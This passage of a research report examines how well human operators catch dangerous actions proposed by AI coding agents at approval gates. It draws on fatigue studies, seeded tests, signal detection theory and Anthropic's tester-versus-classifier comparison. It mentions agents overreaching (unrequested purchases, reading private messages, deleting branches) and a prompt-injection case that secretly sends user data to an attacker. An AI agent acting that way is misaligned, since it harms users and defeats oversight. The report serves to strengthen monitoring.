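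Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then used the trial's records, which covered about 1.07 million women, to follow 360 readers in 46 centres. They tracked how each reader's decisions changed over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Most readers took over two hours to read 200 cases.

Readers got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 seconds by the 200th case. They also became stricter about which women to recall, and the recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the end. The rate at which they found cancers did not measurably change, so nearly all the recalls they stopped making would have been false alarms.

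The data rule out a collapse in detection, but the finding of no change is still compatible with a modest decline. For every five further cases, the estimated odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.08%. A session of 200 cases contains about 40 of these five-case steps. Compounded over the whole session, the interval runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about 3%.

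The evidence for the fall in recalls is stronger. Readers became faster and recalled fewer women whether they read the batch forwards or in reverse, so the trend can't be explained by easier cases late in the batch. It also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, so it wasn't caused by quick, relaxed readers choosing to work for longer.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a less reassuring Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases, the radiologists' false recalls fell by 19% and the cancers they found fell by 5%, or about 0.2 per 1,000 women. The study left out cancers that the screening had missed, so it could not calculate a catch rate. The radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later, or the women most likely to have cancer may have come early in the batch.

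Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter about whom they recalled, but started from different levels of strictness. If a reader starts by recalling women with very faint signs of cancer, becoming stricter removes almost only false alarms, but a reader who is already strict will also miss some real cancers. English readers also spent longer on each case, so speeding up may have reduced their accuracy less.

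Operators at an approval gate probably have less room than the English readers to flag fewer cases safely. Both groups flag a similar share, since the readers recalled between 3% and 5% of women and Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. But English screening found about 81% of the cancers that came to light within three years, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If operators who miss that much flag even fewer commands, they will probably catch fewer dangerous ones as well as raise fewer false alarms.

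### Decision fatigue and the order of cases

Vigilance research is about whether people still notice things. Separate studies of decision fatigue test whether making decisions is itself tiring, so that each decision makes the next one a little worse. Decision fatigue is closer to what an operator does, because the prompt is already on the screen and the operator only has to judge it.

Most of the studies appear to support the idea of decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare and five from finance. One of the finance articles analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that analysts became less accurate, and relied more on rules of thumb, after issuing many forecasts in a day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites earlier research in which doctors prescribed more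 antibiotics as a shift went on, supposedly because a prescription satisfies the patient and ends the visit quickly. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that hospital staff follow hand-washing rules less well later in a shift. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift, but only about 20% of those they saw last.

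Researchers have explained both doctors prescribing more antibiotics and surgeons scheduling fewer operations as tired people choosing the easy option, even though the doctors are doing more and the surgeons less. Andersson and colleagues object that studies in this field rarely state in advance which choice counts as the easy one. If researchers can decide that after seeing the data, almost any change over the day will look like decision fatigue.

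The best-known study concerns Israeli parole judges. They were much more likely to grant parole early in the day or just after a food break, and the researchers concluded that tired judges defaulted to the safe decision of keeping the prisoner in prison. That conclusion holds only if the order of cases was close to random, as the researchers believed. Critics argued mainly that the study exaggerated the effect. An unpublished follow-up found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results.

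In an invented example, a parole board that never tires and applies the same standard all day hears 12 cases between two breaks. The first six prisoners have lawyers and the last six do not. Prisoners with lawyers present better cases, so the board releases three of the first six but only one of the last six. The order of the cases alone makes the release rate fall from 50% to 17% before each break and recover immediately afterwards. Judges who avoided opening a long file just before lunch would produce a similar pattern if the files that end in release take longer to read.

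An approval log can mislead in the same way. A coding agent often starts a task by reading files and finishes by changing or publishing something, so the riskier requests come towards the end. A careful user would refuse more of them, and would seem from the log to be growing more alert. A reviewer on an evening shift may also serve users in another country, whose requests differ from the morning's. To find out how hours of work affect a reviewer, researchers need to compare tired and fresh people on the same requests.

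### Tired and fresh nurses answering the same calls

Andersson and colleagues made this comparison at 1177 direct, a Swedish telephone service where specialist nurses advise callers and rate on a five-point scale how urgently each one needs to be seen in person. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and both groups take calls from the same queue in practically random order. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with just over half an hour and about four calls for the afternoon nurses.

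The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often fall back on the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, because sending a caller to hospital is a safe answer for a nurse who doesn't want to ask more questions. The researchers fixed these predictions and the method of analysis before they could see the data, so they could not choose a convenient definition of fatigue afterwards.

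Neither prediction came true. The odds that a nurse chose the personal default were 7% higher in the tired group, with an interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. Nurses chose their default in roughly half of these calls, so even the top of that interval would mean a rise of only about five percentage points. Tired nurses rated calls 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, a small difference that may be chance. The researchers also compared calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, and the small differences they found were in the opposite direction to both predictions. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

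In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think a more likely explanation than fatigue is that people call about different problems later in the day, partly because local clinics have closed. A researcher who used the time of day as a measure of fatigue, as many earlier studies did, would have found a substantial effect and could have reached the opposite conclusion.

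This study is the strongest test of decision fatigue over a working day. Its records cover 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the comparison of shifts uses at most 9,648 calls and the comparison of breaks at most 3,794. The researchers inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so some of them may have been paperwork. They did not ask the nurses how tired they felt. The comparison of shifts covers only weekday afternoons, so it provides no evidence about night shifts.

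The study did not measure mistakes, which is its most important limit for approval gates. Nobody checked whether callers whom nurses told to wait should have gone to hospital. If tired nurses rated some callers too high and others too low, the average would hardly change. The nurses also used software that guides them through each patient's symptoms, which may have kept their decisions steady even if their attention lapsed.

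The nurses' work is also slower and more varied than approving commands. A typical call lasted 6.6 minutes, and a nurse took about 21 calls in a normal shift. Some of Anthropic's testers answered more than twice as many prompts in one session. The nurses' results are good evidence that six hours of demanding work need not change a person's decisions much, but they provide little evidence about the effect of seeing the same kind of prompt hundreds of times.

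### Why the results differ

| Reviewers | Length of work compared | Change with time | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage screeners (Buser and colleagues) | Up to 60 minutes | Fewer catches, but only at a fast pace | Few inserted items, and nobody assigned the pace |
| Baggage screeners (Meuter and Lacherez) | Up to 30 minutes | Catch rate down from 94% to 87% at a fast pace, stable otherwise | Busy periods may bring different bags |
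| Mammogram readers in England (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues) | Up to 200 cases, usually over two hours | About 30% fewer recalls, no clear change in catches | A modest decline in catches would fit the data |
| Mammogram readers in Norway | First 100 cases | 19% fewer false recalls, 5% fewer cancers found | Harder or riskier cases may not have been evenly spread |
| Telephone nurses (Andersson and colleagues) | 6.5 hours against about half an hour | No clear change in ratings | No measure of mistakes |

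Nobody in these studies measured how many dangers a reviewer catches in the seventh hour of a shift compared with the first. Most of the studies with a known correct answer for each item cover only an hour or two, and the one study that runs to the end of a shift has no correct answers to check decisions against. The study of English mammogram readers comes closest to filling this gap, because the trend was similar when the researchers counted cases from the start of the working day and ignored short breaks. However, that count stops at 200 cases, which is well short of eight hours of reading.

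Within that limit, some of the disagreement disappears once we identify the easy choice in each job. For a mammogram reader, it is to find nothing and move on to the next case. For a baggage screener, it is to let the bag through. Both groups drifted towards the easy choice. A tired loan officer might drift towards refusing loans, because refusal leaves things as they are and nobody will blame the officer for a loan the bank did not make. The parole judges, if they did tire, also drifted towards refusal.

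An operator approving an AI agent's actions is more like the baggage screener than the loan officer, because approving lets the work continue, while refusing stops the agent and may bring another prompt or a complaint from the user. Tired operators are therefore likely to approve more, which lowers both the catch rate and the number of false alarms. A tired loan officer who refused more would catch more bad loans while judging each application less carefully, so a reviewer's catch rate can rise even as their judgement gets worse. Researchers cannot apply results about loan officers or judges to AI approvals until they have checked which answer is easier to give.

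Control over the pace of work probably explains another part. Mammograms stay on the screen until the reader decides, whereas Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment. Baggage screeners had at most 20 seconds per bag, and their detection held steady until the pace rose. A command at an approval gate also waits for an answer, so operators are more like the mammogram readers, at least until a queue builds up.

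The evidence on breaks is mixed. In *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance*, security officers performed equally well over a simulated hour whether they took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes or none at all. Choosing when to stop may matter more. Screeners in the long-session group at the airport, who could choose when to stop, reported feeling more engaged than those who kept to 20 minutes, though they may also have enjoyed taking part in an experiment.

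Among the English mammogram readers, a break mainly reset how readily they recalled women. They recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and about 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, and in both cases the rate then fell. The extra recalls after a break were mostly false alarms, so a rise in refused prompts after lunch would not by itself show that operators' judgement had improved.

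People in these jobs also get more feedback than operators who approve an agent's actions. Airport screeners learned immediately whether an image they had just judged contained an inserted item, so in every session they were reminded that dangers occur and saw what they had missed. Operators rarely learn whether they were right to approve or refuse a command. Since feedback reduced the decline in Mackworth's own experiments, operators could do worse than screeners even with the same hours and pace.

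The reviewers in these studies were also experts. English mammogram readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and with that much practice they can often tell at a glance whether something looks wrong. *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* (Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019) suggests why experience might protect against fatigue. The researchers tested how well 38 Australian power-grid controllers recognised the telling features of a fault, then measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain during two 20-minute periods of normal work. Blood oxygen rose less in the controllers who recognised these features best, which suggests that the work took them less effort. The researchers did not measure mistakes, and 20 minutes is a small part of a shift, so it is only a guess that these controllers could also work longer before their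 performance dropped.

Differences between people may matter more than how long they work. In Buser and colleagues' model, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catches as time on task, pace, time of day and the date combined. If the same is true of approvals, an employer could gain more by choosing and training operators well than by shortening their sessions, and an average over all operators could hide a few who decline badly.

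### A simulated day of approvals

The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell much more steeply within a session than any catch rate in the field studies did, though a session is shorter than a shift.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, simulated a whole day of supervising an AI assistant. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry oversaw the simulated assistant as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

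One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight of the necessary actions by itself and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

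People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach, those with the AI model blocked 54%, and those with standing rules blocked about 40%. The group with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action.

The people with rules let more overreach through, even though they saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18. The two approval figures are not quite comparable, because people with "never" rules did not see the actions those rules blocked, which they would presumably have refused. But this explains only part of the gap. Of all the overreach in the group with rules, including what the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% went ahead. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel already protected, but Yan's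 data cannot show whether that is the reason.

The experiment cannot show what happens over a shift, because its "day" lasted about 11 minutes. Participants who decided on every action spent 142 seconds in total on their decisions, or about eight seconds per decision. That leaves hardly any time for fatigue to develop, and 18 varied prompts are too few for much habituation.

Yan does not compare early decisions with late ones, and the design would make such a comparison misleading. In the group that saw every prompt, people approved 88% of the overreach in the morning scene, 35% in the afternoon and 29% in the evening. The order of the cases alone could produce this decline, as in the invented parole example, even if people did not become more careful during the day. The only overreach in the morning was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would welcome, while the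 later scenes contained purchases, a permanent deletion and the reading of private data.

The mix of actions was also unlike a real queue. Seven of the 18 actions (39%) went beyond the user's request, so participants had no chance to get used to a long run of harmless prompts. No real money or data was at stake, and participants played a user supervising their own assistant, not a reviewer handling requests from strangers. Neither Yan's experiment nor Anthropic's followed people through a working shift of approving an agent's actions, so any estimate of how they perform in the last hour has to come from data on nurses, screeners and radiologists.

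## Error rate and how to measure it when dangerous actions are rare

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which of the actions an operator saw were dangerous. An approval log doesn't show this, because a dangerous action the operator missed is recorded like any other approval.

### Why ordinary logs hide misses

An organisation that counts only reported incidents will leave out wrongly approved actions whose damage goes unnoticed. If an agent deletes a live database, somebody notices within minutes, but if it copies a password to a stranger's server, the company may find out a year later or never. Breast screening programmes have better information about their misses because missed cancers tend to cause symptoms later, while most badly approved commands leave no such trace.

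An auditor could instead take a random sample of approved actions and examine each one closely, but this takes a lot of work when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the operator catches half of the dangerous ones. About one approval in 2,000 is then a miss, so the auditor would have to examine roughly 40,000 approvals to find 20 misses.

A small audit that finds no failures is weak evidence that the failure rate is low. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies an old statistical rule to people who check AI drafts. After k audits without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/k, which is 1% for 300 approvals. But if only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator who approves everything has a failure rate of 0.1% and would pass an audit of 300 approvals about three times in four.

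### Seeded tests and threat image projection

The alternative is to use seeded tests, which are known dangerous actions that the organisation places among the real prompts and never executes. The operator should refuse every test, so the catch rate is the share of tests refused.

Airports have long done this using a method called threat image projection, which supplied the catch rates in the airport study by Buser and colleagues. The X-ray system occasionally adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag. After the screener decides whether the bag looks suspicious, the system reveals that the item was fake, and the screener can inspect the real bag without it. Each long session in the study contained only five or six of these pictures, but the 1,170 sessions included around 6,000 in total, or nearly 300 per screener.

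An approval gate could work in much the same way. When the agent proposes a harmless command, the software holds it back and shows the operator a dangerous one instead. It records the operator's answer but never runs the dangerous command, even if the operator approves it. It then shows the original command for a separate decision.

Commands are harder to fake than X-ray images because an operator judges a command partly by what came before it. If the user asked for a spelling correction and the agent proposes to wipe a server, the operator can tell it is a test. A person or another AI model therefore has to write each test to fit the task in that session.

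Seeded tests also change the behaviour they measure, because they make dangerous actions more common in the review queue and people catch more of what they see often. If an operator normally sees one dangerous action a day and the employer adds ten tests, the operator now sees eleven. Telling operators that they missed a test also reminds them to pay attention. An employer may welcome both effects because they improve the review, but the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the rate on a day without tests.

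### One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was a seeded test of this kind. A research vendor recruited the testers for what they believed was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic compared how each tester responded to the one dangerous command with how its auto mode classifier judged the same command.

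The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier's rate stayed flat however long the session lasted, while the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5%.

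The overall figure of 13.6% is fairly precise, with a sampling error range of about 12% to 16%. The fall from 17% to 5% is much less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and the experiment did not observe anybody getting worse. The testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have clicked quickly from the start, since those who read every command slowly get through fewer of them.

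Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group. If every tester was in one of the two groups, an overall rate of 13.6% would imply about 750 early testers and 300 late ones, and the difference between their catch rates would be far too large to be due to chance. But testers who saw the command after, for example, 30 prompts may belong to neither group, so the late group could be much smaller. If it contained 40 people, a catch rate of 5% would mean that two of them caught the command, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 17%.

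The article also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. This is a serious gap, because someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones without reading any. The testers probably did better than chance, since Claude Code users refuse only about 3% of prompts, but the published figures do not confirm this.

The testers had little at stake in an artificial setting, and they may not have been good at reading shell commands. The article's text describes them as professional testers, but the caption on Anthropic's chart calls them developers. People guarding their own production database might refuse far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but this experiment cannot show how many more.

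Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a reason to want the classifier to do well. The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier, because Anthropic probably used the same idea of danger to choose them as it did to build the classifier. A fairer comparison would use commands chosen by someone who had never seen the classifier's rules, and would report false alarms for both sides.

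### Telling lost sensitivity from a stricter criterion

If the fall from 17% to 5% is real, it could reflect lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion. These explanations can be distinguished only by measuring the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

The usual method comes from signal detection theory. It assumes that every prompt gives the operator some impression of danger, which may be weak or strong. Dangerous actions look more dangerous on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some safe commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. The operator refuses whenever the impression passes a cut-off. If the impressions for both kinds follow bell curves of the same width, two numbers describe the operator completely:

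d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(16%) is about −1 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When d′ is 0, the operator cannot tell dangerous actions from safe ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A positive c means the operator leans towards approving.

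The catch rates in the table below are from Anthropic. The false-alarm rates are invented, although the 3% rate is close to the share of prompts that Claude Code users refuse.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, sensitivity lost | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, criterion stricter | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
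| Late, most prompts unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

If the false alarm rate stays at 3%, the fall in the catch rate is due entirely to lower sensitivity, and d′ drops from 0.93 to 0.24. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.5%, d′ stays at 0.93, and the operator has only become more reluctant to refuse.

In the second row, c also rises, although the operator still needs as strong an impression of danger as before and the false-alarm rate has therefore not changed. The rise occurs because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which has moved down now that dangerous actions make a weaker impression. An analyst who looked at c alone would wrongly conclude that the operator had become stricter about evidence. The false-alarm rate is the better guide to whether the cut-off has moved.

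New instructions can correct a drifted criterion but not a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an employer tells operators to refuse anything that looks at all doubtful. An operator whose criterion has drifted can return to the old one, and will again catch 17% of dangerous actions while refusing 3% of safe ones. An operator whose d′ has fallen to 0.24 would have to refuse about 12% of safe actions to catch the same 17% of dangerous ones, and about 41% to catch half. That would almost stop work while providing very little protection. This operator needs a rest, or a prompt that makes the effect of the command easier to see.

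Even a d′ of 0.93 is poor. An operator at that level would have to refuse about 18% of safe actions to catch half of the dangerous ones, so better instructions alone would not have made Anthropic's testers perform well.

The last row of the table shows a third possibility, an operator who judges as well as ever and keeps the same cut-off but reads only 29% of the prompts and approves the rest unread. Catches and false alarms then fall in the same proportion. The formulas give a moderate loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although the operator's sensitivity and criterion have not changed. This may be the most realistic row for an approval gate, because habituation would be expected to make operators approve without reading.

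Researchers can detect such lapses by varying how obvious the danger is. A person who is looking will notice the most blatant signals even if their judgement is poor, so missing those signals points to a lapse. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study of this design in which the decline in vigilance was accompanied by a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Later studies with the same approach found robust evidence only for the changes in criterion and lapses. An employer could use this method by including a few unmistakable dangers among the seeded tests. Anthropic called all of its test commands clearly dangerous, which suggests that many of its testers' misses were lapses in reading rather than errors of judgement.

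Yan's simulated day provides a false-alarm rate for people approving AI actions. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66, much better than any row in the table. The comparison is loose, because the figures pool 34 people and 18 very different actions, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Still, the results show that an ordinary person who has few prompts to answer, and sees a plain description of each action, can tell overreach from necessary actions reasonably well.

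In real work the false-alarm rate is easy to estimate, because an operator sees hundreds of safe prompts a day and about 430 in each period would be enough to tell a rate of 3% from one of 0.5%. The rate is hard to interpret, though, because operators refuse some safe commands for reasons unrelated to danger. One remedy is to ask for a reason with every refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems separate the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. That distinction alone would help. Another remedy is to plant harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder that the software can rebuild in a minute, because refusing one of these is clearly a false alarm.

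### How many tests it takes to see a decline

An employer who wants to know whether operators get worse has to compare two periods, such as the first and last two hours of a shift. Let p₁ and p₂ be the catch rates in the two periods and p̄ their average. The number of seeded tests needed in each period is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided 5% test, which reports a change by mistake 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 17% to 5%, p̄ is 0.11 and the calculation runs

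n = (0.867 + 0.365)² ÷ 0.12² ≈ 105.5

The employer therefore needs 106 tests in each period, or 212 altogether.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on the size of the drop. Detecting a drop from 80% to 40% would take only 23 tests per period, while detecting a drop from 94% to 87%, which is what happened to baggage screeners at a fast pace, would take 275. Small declines in good operators are therefore the hardest to detect.

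One operator cannot take this many tests in one shift. Adding 212 tests to 1,000 real prompts would make more than one prompt in six dangerous, so dangerous prompts would no longer be rare. The employer has to spread the tests over many operators or many days, which creates a scheduling problem.

Pooling 106 tests from ten operators gives less information than 106 tests from 106 operators, because an operator who misses one test is likely to miss the next. Lijo simulated 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, with an AI tool whose effect varied from worker to worker. When the analysis treated all the tasks as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. A method that left out one worker at a time and repeated the calculation produced intervals that contained it 95% of the time. For approvals, the simplest protection is to test the same operators early and late in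 a shift and compare each operator's two results, which removes the stable differences between people.

Very small samples can also make d′ infinite. An operator who catches none of ten tests has a catch rate of 0%, and z(0%) is minus infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of tests, and to make the same correction for false alarms. This keeps d′ finite, but a d′ based on ten tests is still nearly useless for judging an individual.

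### Silent defects and confident reviewers

Operators' confidence would be much easier to measure than their catch rate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people overseeing a coding agent know when they have missed something.

In their study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail with a comment explaining the problem, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the check. For example, one program was supposed to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

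Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but give no comparable percentage. Such a figure would mean little, because nobody could hand in a task until the check had passed. Still, participants dealt with faults when something outside their own judgement signalled them, and missed them more often than not when nothing did. They missed them even though silent defects were not rare in the study, appearing in a third of all tasks.

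Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they resolved it. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the code met every requirement. Of the 43 silent defects they left unresolved, 34 came with a rating of 4 or 5. In the first three tasks, the average rating was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their results after the third task helped them resolve more silent defects, 51% in the last three tasks compared with 28% in the first three, but their average ratings were still close, at 4.22 and 3.94.

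Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work was somewhat more informative. Their ratings averaged 4.14 when they had resolved the silent defect and 3.49 when they had not. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's answers with each other, since people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others. Gaze and heart signals did not reliably separate resolved from unresolved defects.

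A log that counted clicks or tests would have made most of the participants look like careful reviewers. In 65 of the 71 tasks they went beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of those they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and missed what it meant.

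Knowledge of the work mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But if a failure makes people careful for only a short time, a seeded test with feedback will have the same brief effect, and an employer who schedules a second test soon after the first will measure an unusually alert operator.

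These tasks took several minutes each and ended with a piece of finished code, so the 39% is not a catch rate for approval prompts. The detection rate also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a different set of six defects could easily have given an average of 20% or 60%.

### Disagreement over what counts as dangerous

A seeded test has a right answer only if people agree that the action is dangerous. They will agree about a command that erases a production database, but many real requests are less clear-cut.

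In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately including many hard cases, such as installing a new software package or releasing code to a test server. Three reviewers labelled each action as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the most cautious called only 45 safe. If the cautious reviewer's labels were used to measure errors, an operator who applied the relaxed reviewer's view without error would flag at most 38 of the 80 actions the cautious reviewer considered risky, and would appear to miss more than half.

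Turan's three reviewers, however, were characters played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with strict compliance. The instructions to the model built in some of the disagreement, and the hard cases lowered the score further. The score of 0.52 illustrates the problem, but an employer cannot use it to predict how much a team of human operators would disagree.

Yan's experiment provides better evidence that people disagree. The study classed all seven overreach actions as ones that should be refused. Yet among the participants who decided on every action, 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, and only 12% refused the call to the airport.

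The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that they decided whether to grant permission based on how far the action reached, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and what environment it was running in. A fixed list of dangerous commands is therefore not enough. The same deletion can be routine on a test machine and disastrous on a live one, so whoever writes a seeded test has to specify the situation as well as the command.

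Before showing operators a test action, employers could ask several experienced people to judge it independently, without knowing that it is a test, and count it towards the catch rate only if nearly all of them would refuse it. Disputed actions are still worth showing to operators, because their answers reveal how much risk each operator accepts.

### Whether planted dangers are easier to catch than real ones

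The tests that everybody agrees on are likely to be the easiest, because real dangers are often disguised, by an attacker or by accident.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the approval prompt showed a command, such as one to run a setup script, but not what it would do to the files, so the user did not have enough information to decide. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison gives an example of a deliberate attack in which a software package tells the agent to download model files before running the tests, and the download tool secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. An operator who catches every command to wipe a disk may still approve the setup script and the download.

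Research on automatic code review suggests how large the gap could be. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) gave five AI models 100 short pieces of code with planted bugs and 50 real changes in which developers had fixed a bug. They scored the models on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bugs found with the share of reported bugs that were genuine. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

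Differences other than planting explain part of that drop. The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with five for the changes with planted bugs, and bugs are harder to find in longer changes. Kumar and colleagues also generated the answers for the real changes automatically by treating every altered passage as the location of a bug, although developers often tidy up unrelated code at the same time. On a separate set of 50 real changes with answers written by hand, the same model scored 0.364, which is well above 0.066 but still less than half its score on planted bugs.

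The detection rate also depends on the kind of error planted. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs against company filings, and some of the briefs contained one planted wrong figure. When the figure belonged to another company, and so appeared twice in the brief, the reviewer caught it 89% of the time. It caught the other kinds of error between 44% and 67% of the time. Lijo had planned to compare these results with natural mistakes, but the AI that drafted the briefs made none in 140 attempts.

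Both studies tested AI reviewers, so their percentages do not apply to people. The reason for the gap probably does, since a short, self-contained and familiar error is easier for anybody to find. Anthropic's classifier also did better on planted cases. It blocked 89% of the planted commands in the August experiment but had caught only 83% of 52 real overeager actions in March, though the real sample was tiny and the classifier may have improved in between. Anthropic also warns readers not to treat the classifier's 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks as its miss rate on real traffic.

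A catch rate from seeded tests is therefore more trustworthy as a comparison than as an absolute figure. If operators refuse 80% of the tests in the first hour and 50% of equally difficult ones in the last, they have almost certainly become worse at catching real dangers too, even if the true rates are lower. This comparison depends on the tests being equally difficult. If detection rates differ as widely between tests as they did between defects in the study of silent defects, an employer who happens to schedule the easy tests in the morning would see a steep decline even if operators' performance stayed the same. Assigning tests to periods at random avoids this bias.

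An organisation's own past incidents are probably the best source of realistic tests. Anthropic's incident log records a deletion of shared branches that would make a good test, because it looked like ordinary tidying up. Such incidents are scarce, and operators who have heard about one will recognise it, so the details have to change each time.

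## Approval latency and what a fast or slow decision shows

Latency is an attractive early warning because every prompt provides a measurement, while the catch rate depends on a small number of seeded tests. But a long delay can come from careful reading, a busy queue or a lunch break, so an employer has to measure these parts separately to learn something about the operator.

### The parts of approval latency

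Approval latency starts when the agent requests permission and the software pauses it. Waiting time lasts until the prompt is open in front of the operator, and review time lasts from then until the decision. The table divides both periods further and gives invented times, in seconds, for a typical prompt early and late in a shift.

| Part | Timestamp that ends it | First hour | Seventh hour |
|---|---|---|---|
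| Queueing | The software alerts an operator | 10 | 45 |
| Noticing | The operator responds to the alert, for example by clicking it | 5 | 6 |
| Opening | The full prompt appears on the screen | 3 | 3 |
| Reading | The operator last scrolls or opens a file | 30 | 4 |
| Deciding | The operator presses "approve" or "refuse" | 12 | 2 |
| Total | | 60 | 60 |

Total approval latency is one minute in both hours, so a manager who tracks only that figure would see no change. But review time has fallen from 42 seconds to six, and time in the queue has grown by almost as much. The two changes may well be connected, since a reviewer who can see a queue building up has a reason to hurry. Adding a second reviewer could shorten the queue and let both people read more carefully, and the total might still fall.

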